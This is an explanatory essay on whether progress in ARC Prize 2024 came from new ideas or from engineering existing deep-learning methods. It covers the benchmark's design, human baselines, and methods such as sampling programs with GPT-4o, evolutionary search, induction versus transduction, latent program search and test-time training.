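# Did ARC Prize 2024 progress come from new ideas or from engineering existing deep-learning methods?

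## The benchmark and Chollet's claim that new ideas were needed, 2019 to June 2024

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of 1,000 grid puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. Chollet built it to test whether a machine can handle tasks that neither it nor its programmers had prepared for. For almost five years machines did badly at it. Between June and November 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, ran a public contest called ARC Prize 2024. The best score on the puzzles they kept hidden rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

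The organisers opened the contest by announcing that AI research had stalled for lack of new ideas. It is less clear whether the leading entries contained new ideas or were careful engineering of existing deep-learning methods. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well solvers reuse the rules they infer, notes that reasoning models have nearly saturated the benchmark, so today's scores don't settle the question either.

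### A puzzle worked through

A puzzle has a few demonstration pairs (typically three) and a test input. Each pair contains an input grid and its correct output grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

Here is a made-up puzzle, easier than most real ones. In the first demonstration pair, the input is a black five-by-five grid with a single red cell at the left end of the second row. In the output, the whole second row is red. In the second pair, the input has a blue cell at the left end of the fourth row, and the output has a blue fourth row. So a coloured cell seems to extend into a line across the grid. The test input has a green cell in the top row, but in the middle column. The solver must construct the output by choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every cell, and only an exact match counts.

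The two pairs fit more than one rule. "Fill the cell's whole row" and "draw a line from the cell to the right-hand edge" both reproduce the outputs, but on the test input the first gives five green cells and the second gives three. ARC Prize allowed two attempts per test input, so a solver could submit both answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which first described the format, allowed three, to account for slight ambiguities and slips of the hand. A well-made puzzle would include another pair to rule out one of the two rules. Still, many rules fit any small set of examples, so a solver needs some reason to prefer one.

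The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which children have by about age four. They don't require language or facts about the world.

Chollet and Knoop divide the 1,000 puzzles into four sets. The 400 public training puzzles are easier than the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Another 100 are semi-private. The organisers have not published them but have shown them to commercial models over the internet, so the contents may have leaked. The last 100, on which record scores are measured, are private and never leave the contest's own machines. Chollet and colleagues concede that the evaluation sets may differ in difficulty for people, so a score on one is an unreliable guide to a score on another.

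### How well people do

Two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. Online workers scored much lower. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles, with about ten or twelve people per puzzle. The average success rate on the evaluation set was 60.2% after two attempts and 64.2% after three; on the training set it was 76.2% after three. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation phase dropped out early. Counting all the missing answers as wrong would lower the two-attempt figure to 52.4%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 65.4%.

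For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the answer. The organisers usually call the puzzles "easy for humans", which is true in the sense that somebody in a group of ten will nearly always get the answer, although a typical online worker fails more than a few of them.

Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, traced the contest's 85% target to an earlier New York University study, in which workers averaged about 84% on 40 puzzles from the easier training set. The target was roughly 25 points higher than the average worker later scored on the public evaluation puzzles.

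### Why Chollet expected frozen networks to fail

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilful is more intelligent.

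Under this definition, a high score on a known task is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data or by building in their own knowledge. Chollet's example of the first is a lookup table that stores game situations with the right move for each, and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited generated data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless for a different one. In the second case, if a programmer solves a puzzle and writes the answer into the code, the intelligence is the programmer's. Chollet therefore wanted evaluation puzzles that developers had never seen, and he tried to design puzzles that were hard to generate in bulk as training data.

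Chollet calls a trained neural network whose weights no longer change a "skill program", meaning the product of a learning process. He argues, roughly, that training fits a very flexible curve to many examples, and the curve gives good answers close to those examples. After training, a prompt can only retrieve patterns already in the weights. An ARC puzzle needs a rule that isn't there, and in his view the network has no way to build one.

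In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview from the day the contest opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that large language models (networks trained to predict text) received the puzzles as strings of numbers, which people would struggle with too. Chollet answered that a language model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles copes well with small variations of them, so reading the grids could not be the obstacle. Patel also said that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers by using a grammar book and a dictionary placed in its prompt, which looks a lot like adapting to a new task without changing its weights.

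Chollet granted that language models generalize to some degree, because their limited number of weights forces them to express new patterns in terms of old ones. This concession turns "frozen networks cannot solve novel tasks" into a claim about how far beyond their training data the networks can generalize, and he said more than once in the interview that such questions were empirical.

### The alternative he proposed

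Chollet recommended program synthesis, also called induction, which means finding a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then running it on the test input. For the puzzle above, the program might be "find the coloured cell, then paint its row in that colour".

Chollet sketched such a solver in 2019. The developer first writes a small programming language whose operations express core knowledge. The solver uses that language to generate candidate programs that reproduce the demonstration outputs, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and uses the top three to produce its answers. Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits to be right very often. The larger problem is the number of candidates. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three steps and ten billion of five.

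Deep learning was supposed to limit this explosion, but it plays only a small part in the 2019 sketch, where the developer may train the ranking on programs that solved earlier puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also date the idea of using deep-learning models to guide the search to 2019, but for the details they cite a talk from November 2020. The agenda of AAAI's *Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a symposium Chollet helped organise, lists the talk for 13 November. By the time he spoke to Patel, Chollet was explicit about how search and deep learning would fit together. A search over programs forms the outer structure, one network predicts the most promising next step, and another estimates whether a half-built program is worth continuing or the search should back up.

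Both ingredients were decades old, but there was no good way to merge them. On this reading, a new combination of known parts would have satisfied Chollet. The organisers sometimes asked for more. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), a talk from the last weeks of the contest, Knoop suggested that the missing piece might be "as fundamental as deep learning itself".

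### The record before the contest

Chollet ran the first competition in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $20,000 in prizes. He wanted to know whether the puzzles had an easy shortcut. The winner, icecuber, solved 20% of the private puzzles with brute-force program search and no neural network. No deep-learning entry got above 1%. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers prompted it directly.

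Two more competitions followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. In ARC Prize's timeline, two teams tied for first place in 2023 at 30%. One was MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, which Chollet and colleagues report had reached 33% by the end of that competition. The 33% score is a gain of 13 points in over three years, during which language models went from curiosities to widely used products.

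The organisers took the slow climb as evidence that AI had made little progress towards general intelligence. Another possible explanation is that few people were trying. The 2022 competition drew 118 teams and the 2023 one about 265, compared with 1,430 in 2024. In the talk with Chollet, Knoop recalled that fewer than one in ten of the AI researchers he met in the San Francisco Bay Area had heard of the benchmark. Chollet argued in the Patel interview that researchers flock to benchmarks on which somebody has already made progress, and that the big laboratories had tried ARC and kept quiet about their poor results. He may be right, but unpublished failures are hard to assess. The record up to 2023 is about equally consistent with known methods being unable to do the job and with few people having pushed those methods hard.

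### "AGI progress has stalled"

The contest opened on 11 June 2024. ARC Prize wrote on its home page that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] progress has stalled. New ideas are needed", and that research money and attention were flowing towards a dead end. A day later, ARC Prize (2024) said it aimed to get more researchers working "on new ideas again". That December, ARC Prize explained that it had reached this diagnosis because every notable AI system at the time was a large language model built purely on deep learning. Knoop also complained that the leading laboratories no longer published how their systems worked.

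Chollet told Patel that existing technology had reached a plateau and that the puzzles were meant to be impossible to solve just by applying it, a claim the contest could test.

The rules limited how much computing power an entry could use. Each entry had to attempt the 100 private puzzles in under 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle, on a single P100, an Nvidia graphics processor with perhaps a tenth of the speed of the H100 chips then in use at the large laboratories. Entries had no internet access, so entrants could not use commercial models such as GPT-4o and had to supply their own. The first team to reach 85% would win the grand prize, which Knoop gave as $500,000 on launch day and the organisers later listed as $600,000. Knoop did not expect anyone to win it in the first year. There were also smaller prizes for the best scores and the best papers. Teams had to publish their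 code to receive any prize.

### The techniques, and what "new" could mean

Entrants who did not search for programs mostly relied on transduction, where a model predicts the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the test input. Test-time training updates the model's weights on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it is about to solve, so each puzzle gets its own version of the model. Because two or three pairs are little to train on, augmentation creates extra versions of the puzzle by rotating or reflecting the grids, permuting the colours, or reordering the examples. For instance, a quarter turn of the made-up puzzle changes the rows that filled with colour into columns. Ensembling combines the answers of several models or methods, in the simplest case by giving each of two methods one of the two attempts.

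Whether any of this counts as a new idea depends on what "new" means. A technique can be new to machine learning, meaning nobody had used it on any problem before. It can be familiar elsewhere but new to ARC. Or, whatever its age, it can meet Chollet's demand by letting a system adapt to a task that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for.

Suppose a team is the first to train a language model on ten million computer-generated ARC-style puzzles, and then enters the model with its weights frozen. The approach is new to ARC, but adding training data is the standard remedy for a weak model in machine learning. It also fails Chollet's demand, because he told Patel that generating millions of puzzles in the expectation that some would overlap with the hidden ones would be cheating. Now suppose the team also fine-tunes the model on each puzzle's demonstration pairs before it answers.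 Chollet called that step "effectively a form of program synthesis", because it reassembles building blocks in the weights to fit the task. This second entry does adapt to each puzzle, but it was also trained on the ten million practice puzzles, and we cannot tell from its score alone how much each kind of training contributed.

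## Program search with and without language models, June to December 2024

About a week after the contest opened, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, announced that he had solved half of a sample of public evaluation puzzles with GPT-4o. He did not train or fine-tune any model. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he describes how GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and he kept those that turned every demonstration input into the matching output.

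GPT-4o does far worse when it has to give the answer directly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 9% on the public evaluation puzzles and 5% on the semi-private ones. So most of the score depended on the search, and people soon disagreed about how much credit the model deserved for generating the candidate programs.

### How Greenblatt's method works

GPT-4o accepts images but reads coloured grids badly. Greenblatt found that it could not extract the cell colours from pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12 and made many mistakes even at 8 by 8. He therefore supplied each image with text that gives every cell's colour and spreadsheet-style coordinate, such as B3, and lists the connected shapes of each colour. The text also repeats each shape as if it sat in the top left corner, which makes identical shapes easy to match. When the input and output grids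 have the same size, the text can also list the cells that change. For the made-up puzzle in which a red cell fills its row, the list would show black turning to red at B2, C2, D2 and E2, which makes the rule almost obvious.

The prompt also contains several worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand. Each one contains reasoning about the rule, then reasoning about how to code it, and finally the code. He used one set of examples for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest. A full prompt was about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

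GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle, and the method ran them all on the demonstration inputs. If fewer than 32 programs produced the correct outputs, the method picked the 12 failed programs with the fewest wrong cells. It showed GPT-4o each program's output beside the correct one, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 attempted repairs.

Finally, Greenblatt ran the programs that fitted all the demonstration pairs on the test input and submitted the three most common outputs. A program can fit the pairs with the wrong rule, as "draw a line to the right-hand edge" does in the made-up puzzle, but choosing the most common outputs helps if most of the fitting programs have the right rule. With two attempts, the contest's limit, instead of three, his score fell only from 50% to 48%.

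Greenblatt also reported how the score grew as he added each part:

| Programs per puzzle | Score, three attempts |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 from the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 from the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 from four prompts together | 37% |
| The same 5,120 plus about 3,040 repairs | 50% |

Repair added 13 points, more than any other change, which surprised him. He estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed 1.5 million programs to reach 50%. By that estimate, his six days of work on prompts and repair raised the score nearly as much as a 200-fold increase in sampling would have. Some of this gain came from better grid descriptions, although he changed the worked examples at the same time. That gives some support to Patel's objection that language models have trouble reading the grids.

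These scores come from 100 puzzles and have a standard error of about 5 points. Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a new record, well above the previous 34%, but the 34% was scored on the private puzzles. Commenters pointed out that MindsAI's older entry had also scored a little over 50% on the public puzzles, and Greenblatt said he would not have claimed the record if he had known this.

The organisers then verified a smaller run, which ARC Prize says used 2,048 programs per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give its scores as 42% on the public evaluation puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. The similar scores are evidence against some readers' suspicion that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles and their answers in training, because it should then have done noticeably worse on the unpublished semi-private puzzles. When the organisers opened a separate leaderboard for commercial models,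 they listed the entry under "New Approaches", according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

### How far more sampling could go

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score. At that rate, going from 50% at roughly 8,000 programs per puzzle to the contest's 85% target would take just under 12 doublings, or about 26 million programs per puzzle. ARC Prize put the number at over 100 million.

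Accounting for repair closes most of the gap. Greenblatt measured the gain of 3 points per doubling without repair. Repair fixed about a fifth of the puzzles that were still wrong, so it adds less as the first round improves. With repair, each doubling therefore adds four fifths of 3 points, or 2.4, and gaining 35 points takes 14.6 doublings. Greenblatt judged his 5,120 first-round programs to be about as effective as 4,096 from his best prompt, and doubling 4,096 14.6 times gives almost exactly 100 million. ARC Prize didn't show how it calculated its figure, so the close match may be partly luck.

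Greenblatt expected the straight-line trend to fail within ten more doublings, and both calculations extend past that point, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The result also depends heavily on the slope. If each doubling added 2 percentage points, reaching 85% would take about 760 million programs. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70%, his guess at the time for a typical online worker's score, would take around 2 million programs.

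ARC Prize noted that any brute-force search has a similar curve, in which each fixed gain requires a multiple of the previous effort. People, it said, consider only a handful of possible rules. But Greenblatt's curve describes one model with one set of prompts. He had already raised the whole curve by improving the prompts, and a better model would presumably raise it further.

### What the result said about language models

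Greenblatt used his result to argue against Chollet's claim that a language model with frozen weights does not learn anything from its prompt. He set out three statements that cannot all be true:

- Scoring around 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

He rejected the last, arguing that six thousand random Python programs would solve practically nothing, so GPT-4o must have used the demonstration pairs to get close to the right program before any selection. He added that it learned from them far less well than a person would.

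This argument seems right, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4o used the pairs. A model that ignored them and listed thousands of plausible grid operations (reflect the grid, fill the largest shape and so on) would also beat random Python, and Greenblatt did not report how such a list would score.

Chollet answered, in a response that a commenter reproduced under the post, that Greenblatt's method was program synthesis, with the language model supplying the intuition about where to look. On this view, Greenblatt had built roughly what Chollet had been recommending. But Chollet had wanted networks to guide the search step by step, whereas GPT-4o wrote whole programs and the method ranked them only once they were complete.

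Chollet also called the system "neurosymbolic", a term for combinations of neural networks with explicit rules or code. Greenblatt replied that if the term covers any model with a Python interpreter, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting, because human programmers also do much better with an interpreter. Another commenter thought the claim was still meaningful, because a model that scored well by writing the output grids directly would refute it.

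Mitchell was less impressed than either of them. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she wrote that Greenblatt's method "violates the spirit of the ARC challenge" because it takes so much computation and so much human work on the prompts. She wasn't sure that it did any abstraction at all, and compared it to computer chess, where programs search enormous numbers of positions while good human players recognise the kind of position and search very little.

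Much of this disagreement is about words. Nobody disputed that GPT-4o did badly when it answered directly, or that the method relied on running the programs to find the good ones. The combination can solve the same tasks whether we call it a language model with a tool or a program search with a language model inside.

How to divide the credit also depends partly on definitions. In the comments on Redwood Research's copy of the post, a reader argued that the intelligence lay in how Greenblatt had reshaped the problem. Greenblatt replied that some credit was his and some was GPT-4o's. He had spent much of his time on the prompts and grid descriptions, but the method would not work without a model about as good as GPT-4o. In his 2019 paper, Chollet credits the programmer when they write the solution into the code. Greenblatt did a milder form of this by building in general knowledge of how ARC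 puzzles work, without having seen the semi-private puzzles.

Some of the disagreements were factual. Greenblatt expected ARC to be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale", and gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise the scores. In September the organisers were still saying that new ideas were needed. Mitchell's doubt about abstraction is also partly factual, and the number of samples is relevant to it. Greenblatt got 26% on the public evaluation sample with only 128 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o therefore solved about a quarter of the puzzles without needing thousands of guesses, although 128 is still many more than a person makes.

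### Berman's evolutionary search

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, borrowed Greenblatt's reasoning prompt and put more of the effort into revision. His *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a search modelled on genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selecting and varying the best ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes up to 250 Python functions for a puzzle. The method ranks them by how many demonstration pairs they reproduce exactly, and then by how many cells they get right in the others. For each of the best functions, Claude sees the code and its results and writes several revised versions. The cycle runs for up to four generations and produces up to 500 functions per puzzle from 31 prompts.

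Selecting only the best functions can throw away useful ones. Suppose 30 functions solve the first two demonstration pairs and one function solves only the third. If the search keeps the top ten, it loses that one. Berman therefore ran a second track that puts several parent functions into one prompt, including some that do well on each of the different pairs.

The method scored 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It beat Greenblatt's verified score by about ten points with at most a quarter as many programs. But Claude was also stronger than Greenblatt's model, GPT-4o, which scored 5% alone on the same puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evolutionary search.

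Berman tested the search itself once, on 60 of the easier training puzzles with 200 model calls each. Four generations of 50 functions solved 45 puzzles, while a single batch of 200 solved 42. He took this as confirmation that several generations work better, but a difference of three puzzles in one run is weak evidence. However, training puzzles may understate the benefit. Greenblatt's repair step added only 6 points on training puzzles, less than half what it added on the evaluation set.

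ARC Prize called the approach novel. Berman doubted that more computation of this kind would be enough for general intelligence. A program for an ARC puzzle is easy to check by running it on the demonstration pairs, but most reasoning has no such check, and he suspected it would need a new architecture. Berman recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that OpenAI's o3 passed his score within two weeks. Evolving programs remained useful with later models. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% on the harder successor benchmark with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

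### Brute force as a baseline

Agnis Liukis, competing as alijs, scored 40% on the private puzzles with brute-force program search. This was twice the score of icecuber's brute-force entry in 2020 and 3 points below Greenblatt's semi-private score. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that program search guided by deep learning had not decisively beaten brute-force search.

The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of 100 puzzles. Berman's lead of more than 13 points over Liukis is harder to attribute to chance, but Liukis had to stay within the contest's limits on computing power, while Berman's leaderboard allowed up to $10,000 of spending on commercial models over 500 puzzles.

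Chollet and colleagues also found that the entries to the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private puzzles. Nearly half of those puzzles could therefore be solved with 2020 methods, which used essentially no deep learning. A solver that pooled the entries could have scored 49% only if it picked the right entry for each puzzle.

This counts against Greenblatt's first statement, that scoring around 50% requires some learning on each puzzle. He had anticipated the objection and thought it applied much less to his own method, because GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python rather than combining operations designed for ARC.

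How the methods carry over to new puzzles gives him some support. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists icecuber's solver at 39% on the public evaluation puzzles and notes that its developer had looked at those puzzles while designing it. The solver scored about half that on the private set. Greenblatt's method scored the same on the unpublished, semi-private puzzles as on public ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the semi-private set may be easier than the private one, but GPT-4o's guesses seem to have been less specific to particular puzzles than icecuber's hand-written operations were.

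### Programs and direct predictions solve different puzzles

Li and colleagues won the contest's first-place paper award for a controlled comparison of induction and transduction. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle (induction), and the other learned to write the output grid directly (transduction).

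The team generated the training puzzles from 100 programs, later 160, that it wrote by hand to solve public training puzzles. Each of these "seeds" contains an English description, code for the rule and code that generates suitable input grids. A language model combined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code for them, using similar seeds as a guide. Running that code produced the grids. The largest dataset had 400,000 puzzles.

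In an early comparison with 100,000 puzzles, induction solved 18.8% of the public evaluation set and transduction 15.3%. Together they solved 26.5%, using transduction's prediction only when no program fitted the demonstration pairs. By subtraction, at most about 7.5% of the puzzles were solved by both, so transduction missed at least three fifths of what induction solved. When Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, each type again solved much the same puzzles, so the difference was not just random variation. Induction was better at counting, for example, and transduction at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical.

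With the full dataset, 20,000 sampled programs per puzzle and test-time training for the transduction model, scores rose to 38% for induction, 43% for transduction and 56.75% for the two combined. Subtracting the combined score from the sum of the separate scores gives an overlap of up to about 24% of puzzles, so the stronger models may have solved mostly the same ones.

The advantage almost disappeared under the contest's limits on computing power, which forced the team to drop test-time training and sample only a few hundred programs per puzzle. On the private set, transduction scored 18%, induction scored 4%, and the two combined scored 19%.

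Li and colleagues presented two things as new: their finding that induction and transduction complement each other even with the same data and architecture, and their way of generating puzzles from a few seeds. Earlier research on program synthesis had found induction superior, while MindsAI favoured transduction. Li and colleagues trained their models with ordinary fine-tuning.

They also asked whether training on 400,000 puzzles was cheating, and answered that the real training data was the 160 seeds and the rest was computation. That fairly describes the human labour involved, but the seeds contain a lot of the developers' own knowledge about ARC, which they list as a limitation. They did not think a cleverer program search or more training data would be enough. They wanted programs whose basic steps are carried out by neural networks, but left open how to build them at scale.

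### Searching a learned space of programs

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024), which won the third paper award, uses a related idea. Its system, the Latent Program Network, replaces written programs with points in a space that a neural network learns. Each point is a list of 256 numbers, and nearby points should stand for similar rules.

An encoder network turns each demonstration pair into a point, and the average of those points is the first guess at the rule. A decoder network takes a point and an input grid and predicts the output grid. If the first guess is poor, the decoder will give the correct demonstration outputs a low probability. The system then looks for a better point z by increasing

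Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of the i-th demonstration pair and p is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct output. Because the decoder is a neural network, calculus gives the direction in which to move z at each step. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. At the end, the decoder applies the improved point to the test input.

During training, the network has to predict each pair's output from the other pairs, so the encoder can't copy the answer into the point. Training also includes a step of the search, which raised accuracy on a toy task from 67.5% to 99.5% when the search ran for 100 steps.

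On the public evaluation puzzles, the search doubled the score from 7.75% to 15.5%. Test-time training reached 16% in the same experiments but did worse when computing power was limited. Both scores are far below those of Greenblatt or Li and colleagues, but the network has only 178 million weights and started without a language model or a hand-written programming language. Macfarlane and Bonnet attribute the low scores to the narrow range of programs the network saw in training, which consisted of generated variations on the public training puzzles.

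"Searching Latent Program Spaces" claims a new architecture, with search built into the network and its training. The paper acknowledges that the ingredients had precedents. Earlier systems had searched learned spaces to design molecules and plan delivery-style routes, and at least one had searched a space of simple robot programs. Even so, the architecture departed further from standard practice than Greenblatt's or Berman's method, since both used a commercial model without modifying it.

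## Test-time training and the contest's top scores, 2023 to November 2024

The two best scores on the private puzzles, 55.5% and 53.5%, came from systems that predicted the output grid directly instead of writing programs. Both systems updated their weights on the hidden puzzles' demonstration pairs before answering. The next two entries on the prize list that Chollet and colleagues published scored 40%.

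### The training loop on one puzzle

Suppose the made-up puzzle had three demonstration pairs, one each for a red, a blue and a yellow cell that fills its row. The solver has the answers to the demonstration inputs but not to the test input, so it practises on the demonstrations. It hides the yellow output, shows the model the red and blue pairs with the yellow input, and has it predict the missing grid. Hiding each output in turn gives three small ARC puzzles with known answers.

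Augmentation then multiplies these questions. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used up to 250 per puzzle. Starting from the model's ordinary weights θ₀, the solver then takes a small number of steps towards weights θ that reduce

Σ L(d; θ),

where the sum runs over the practice questions d, and L is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability. With the new weights, the model answers the real test question, this time with all three pairs in its prompt. The solver then goes back to θ₀ for the next puzzle.

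Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A solver that uses LoRA can return to the original model just by discarding the adapter.

Test-time training adds computation and uses the model's mistakes on questions with known answers to change how it processes the grids. It adds no information about the puzzle, because a frozen model has the same demonstration pairs in its prompt.

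### MindsAI's method and argument

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI brought test-time training to ARC in 2023. Their team's score rose from 33% that year to 55.5% in November 2024. The team did not publish its code at the time, so it received no prize. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the method and gives the final score as 58%, not the organisers' 55.5%.

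MindsAI used LongT5, a language model for long texts. Its encoder lets every cell in the puzzle draw on every other cell. In a GPT-style model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the model processes an input grid before it has seen the matching output. GPT-style models of similar size did substantially worse in the team's tests, but the team could not establish whether this restriction was the reason.

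After test-time training, the system answers several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, turns the answers back to the original orientation, and takes a vote. This works because a puzzle has many wrong answers and only one right one, so wrong answers tend to split the vote.

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of the model on the private puzzles, with two hours of computing time on a P100. The scores are percentages:

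| Model and ARC training | Frozen | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about a tenth of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, all the data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about a tenth of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

For the base model, voting added 8 points and test-time training another 26. The large model scored higher with its weights frozen, but test-time training added only 8 points. Cole and Osman suggest that long training on ARC-like puzzles encodes the basics in the network's early layers, so test-time updates can encode what is specific to a puzzle. They may be right, but the two models differ in both size and training data, and a larger model also completes less training in two hours.

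Cole and Osman argue more broadly that deep learning consists of a network and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. On this view, a trained network is only the product of the two, so people who tested frozen networks on ARC and found that they did poorly had left out the optimiser. This is close to Chollet's distinction between a learning process and the "skill program" it produces. Cole and Osman agree with him that solving a puzzle requires learning something new on the spot, but they think ordinary deep-learning methods can do it.

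They give the example of a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might first guess that the answer is the colour of the thinnest line. By then it has already processed the grids for thickness and may have ignored the crossings, so it needs to process the grids again for different features. Updating its weights makes this possible. They also thought writing a general program was harder than drawing the answer, and models that wrote code did worse in their early trials.

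MindsAI's score is good evidence that deep learning could solve over half of the private puzzles without program search. But the 39% in the table also depended on extensive training on ARC-like puzzles, which Cole and Osman call "indispensable".

### The ARChitects' entry

The ARChitects won first prize with a score of 53.5%. In *The LLM ARChitect*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann describe how they adapted Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Such models normally have a vocabulary of over 120,000 tokens, some of which stand for two or three digits. If digits stand for colours, such a token hides the boundary between neighbouring cells. The team cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens and encoded each cell as a separate token. The smaller vocabulary also made the model smaller.

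They then fine-tuned it on roughly 368,000 examples. About 294,000 came from RE-ARC, a program that generates new grids for the 400 public training puzzles. Michael Hodel, who wrote it, was also a member of MindsAI. Most of the other examples were augmented versions of the public evaluation puzzles, and the rest came from ConceptARC, a separate collection of ARC-like puzzles. Another version, which also trained on 200,000 of Li and colleagues' synthetic puzzles, scored 56.5%. That would have beaten MindsAI, but the run finished after the deadline.

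For the contest run, the team modified the loop by splitting the hidden puzzles into two halves, one for each of two graphics processors, and training once on all the demonstration pairs in each half. This took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours available. Training separately on each puzzle had raised the score slightly in tests, but not by enough to justify the extra time.

To produce candidate answers, the model fills in a grid one cell at a time, assigning a probability to each possible colour. The probability of a partial grid is the product of the probabilities of the colours chosen so far. A depth-first search follows each branch until this product falls below a threshold, then backs up and tries the next. It finds every grid above the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, there must be fewer than 20 such grids, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

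The team ran this search on 8 to 16 transformed versions of each puzzle. The model writes grids row by row, so a vertical line, which spans many rows, is harder for it than a horizontal one. Swapping rows and columns can therefore make a puzzle easier.

The system then chooses among the candidates by computing the probability of each one in every view and multiplying the results. A low probability in any view therefore sharply reduces a candidate's score. For example, suppose answer A has probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.10 in three views, and answer B has 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Multiplying favours B, by 0.015 to 0.004, whereas averaging would favour A, by about 0.32 to 0.25.

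Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, a follow-up paper, justify this rule with a known result that they trace to Geoffrey Hinton. Let P be the true distribution over answers, P̂ⱼ the model's distribution in view j, and P̄ the geometric mean of the m views, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

KL(P‖P̄) = (1/m) Σ KL(P‖P̂ⱼ) + log Z,

where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution is from the true one, and Z is the total of the geometric means before rescaling. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the views are on average, and the more they disagree, the greater the advantage. The result doesn't guarantee that the combination beats the best single view, or that its top answer is correct.

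In practice the rule worked well. On the public evaluation set, choosing by product scored 71.6%, compared with 66.6% for adding up the probabilities. The follow-up also reports how the score rose as the team added each part to a 3-billion-weight model and to the 8-billion-weight one:

| Parts included | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, frozen | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
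| One candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Choice by product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training added about 26 points to each model, more than any other part. But for the larger model, the three later steps together added 27 points. They might have added a different amount without test-time training, because the order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute.

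### Taking the loop apart

Akyürek and colleagues at MIT won the second paper award for a study of which parts of the loop matter. They ran most of their tests with a 1-billion-weight version of Llama on 80 public evaluation puzzles. Test-time training raised the number of puzzles it solved from 5 to 29. The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but the drops in score it reports for each part only make sense if these figures are counts.

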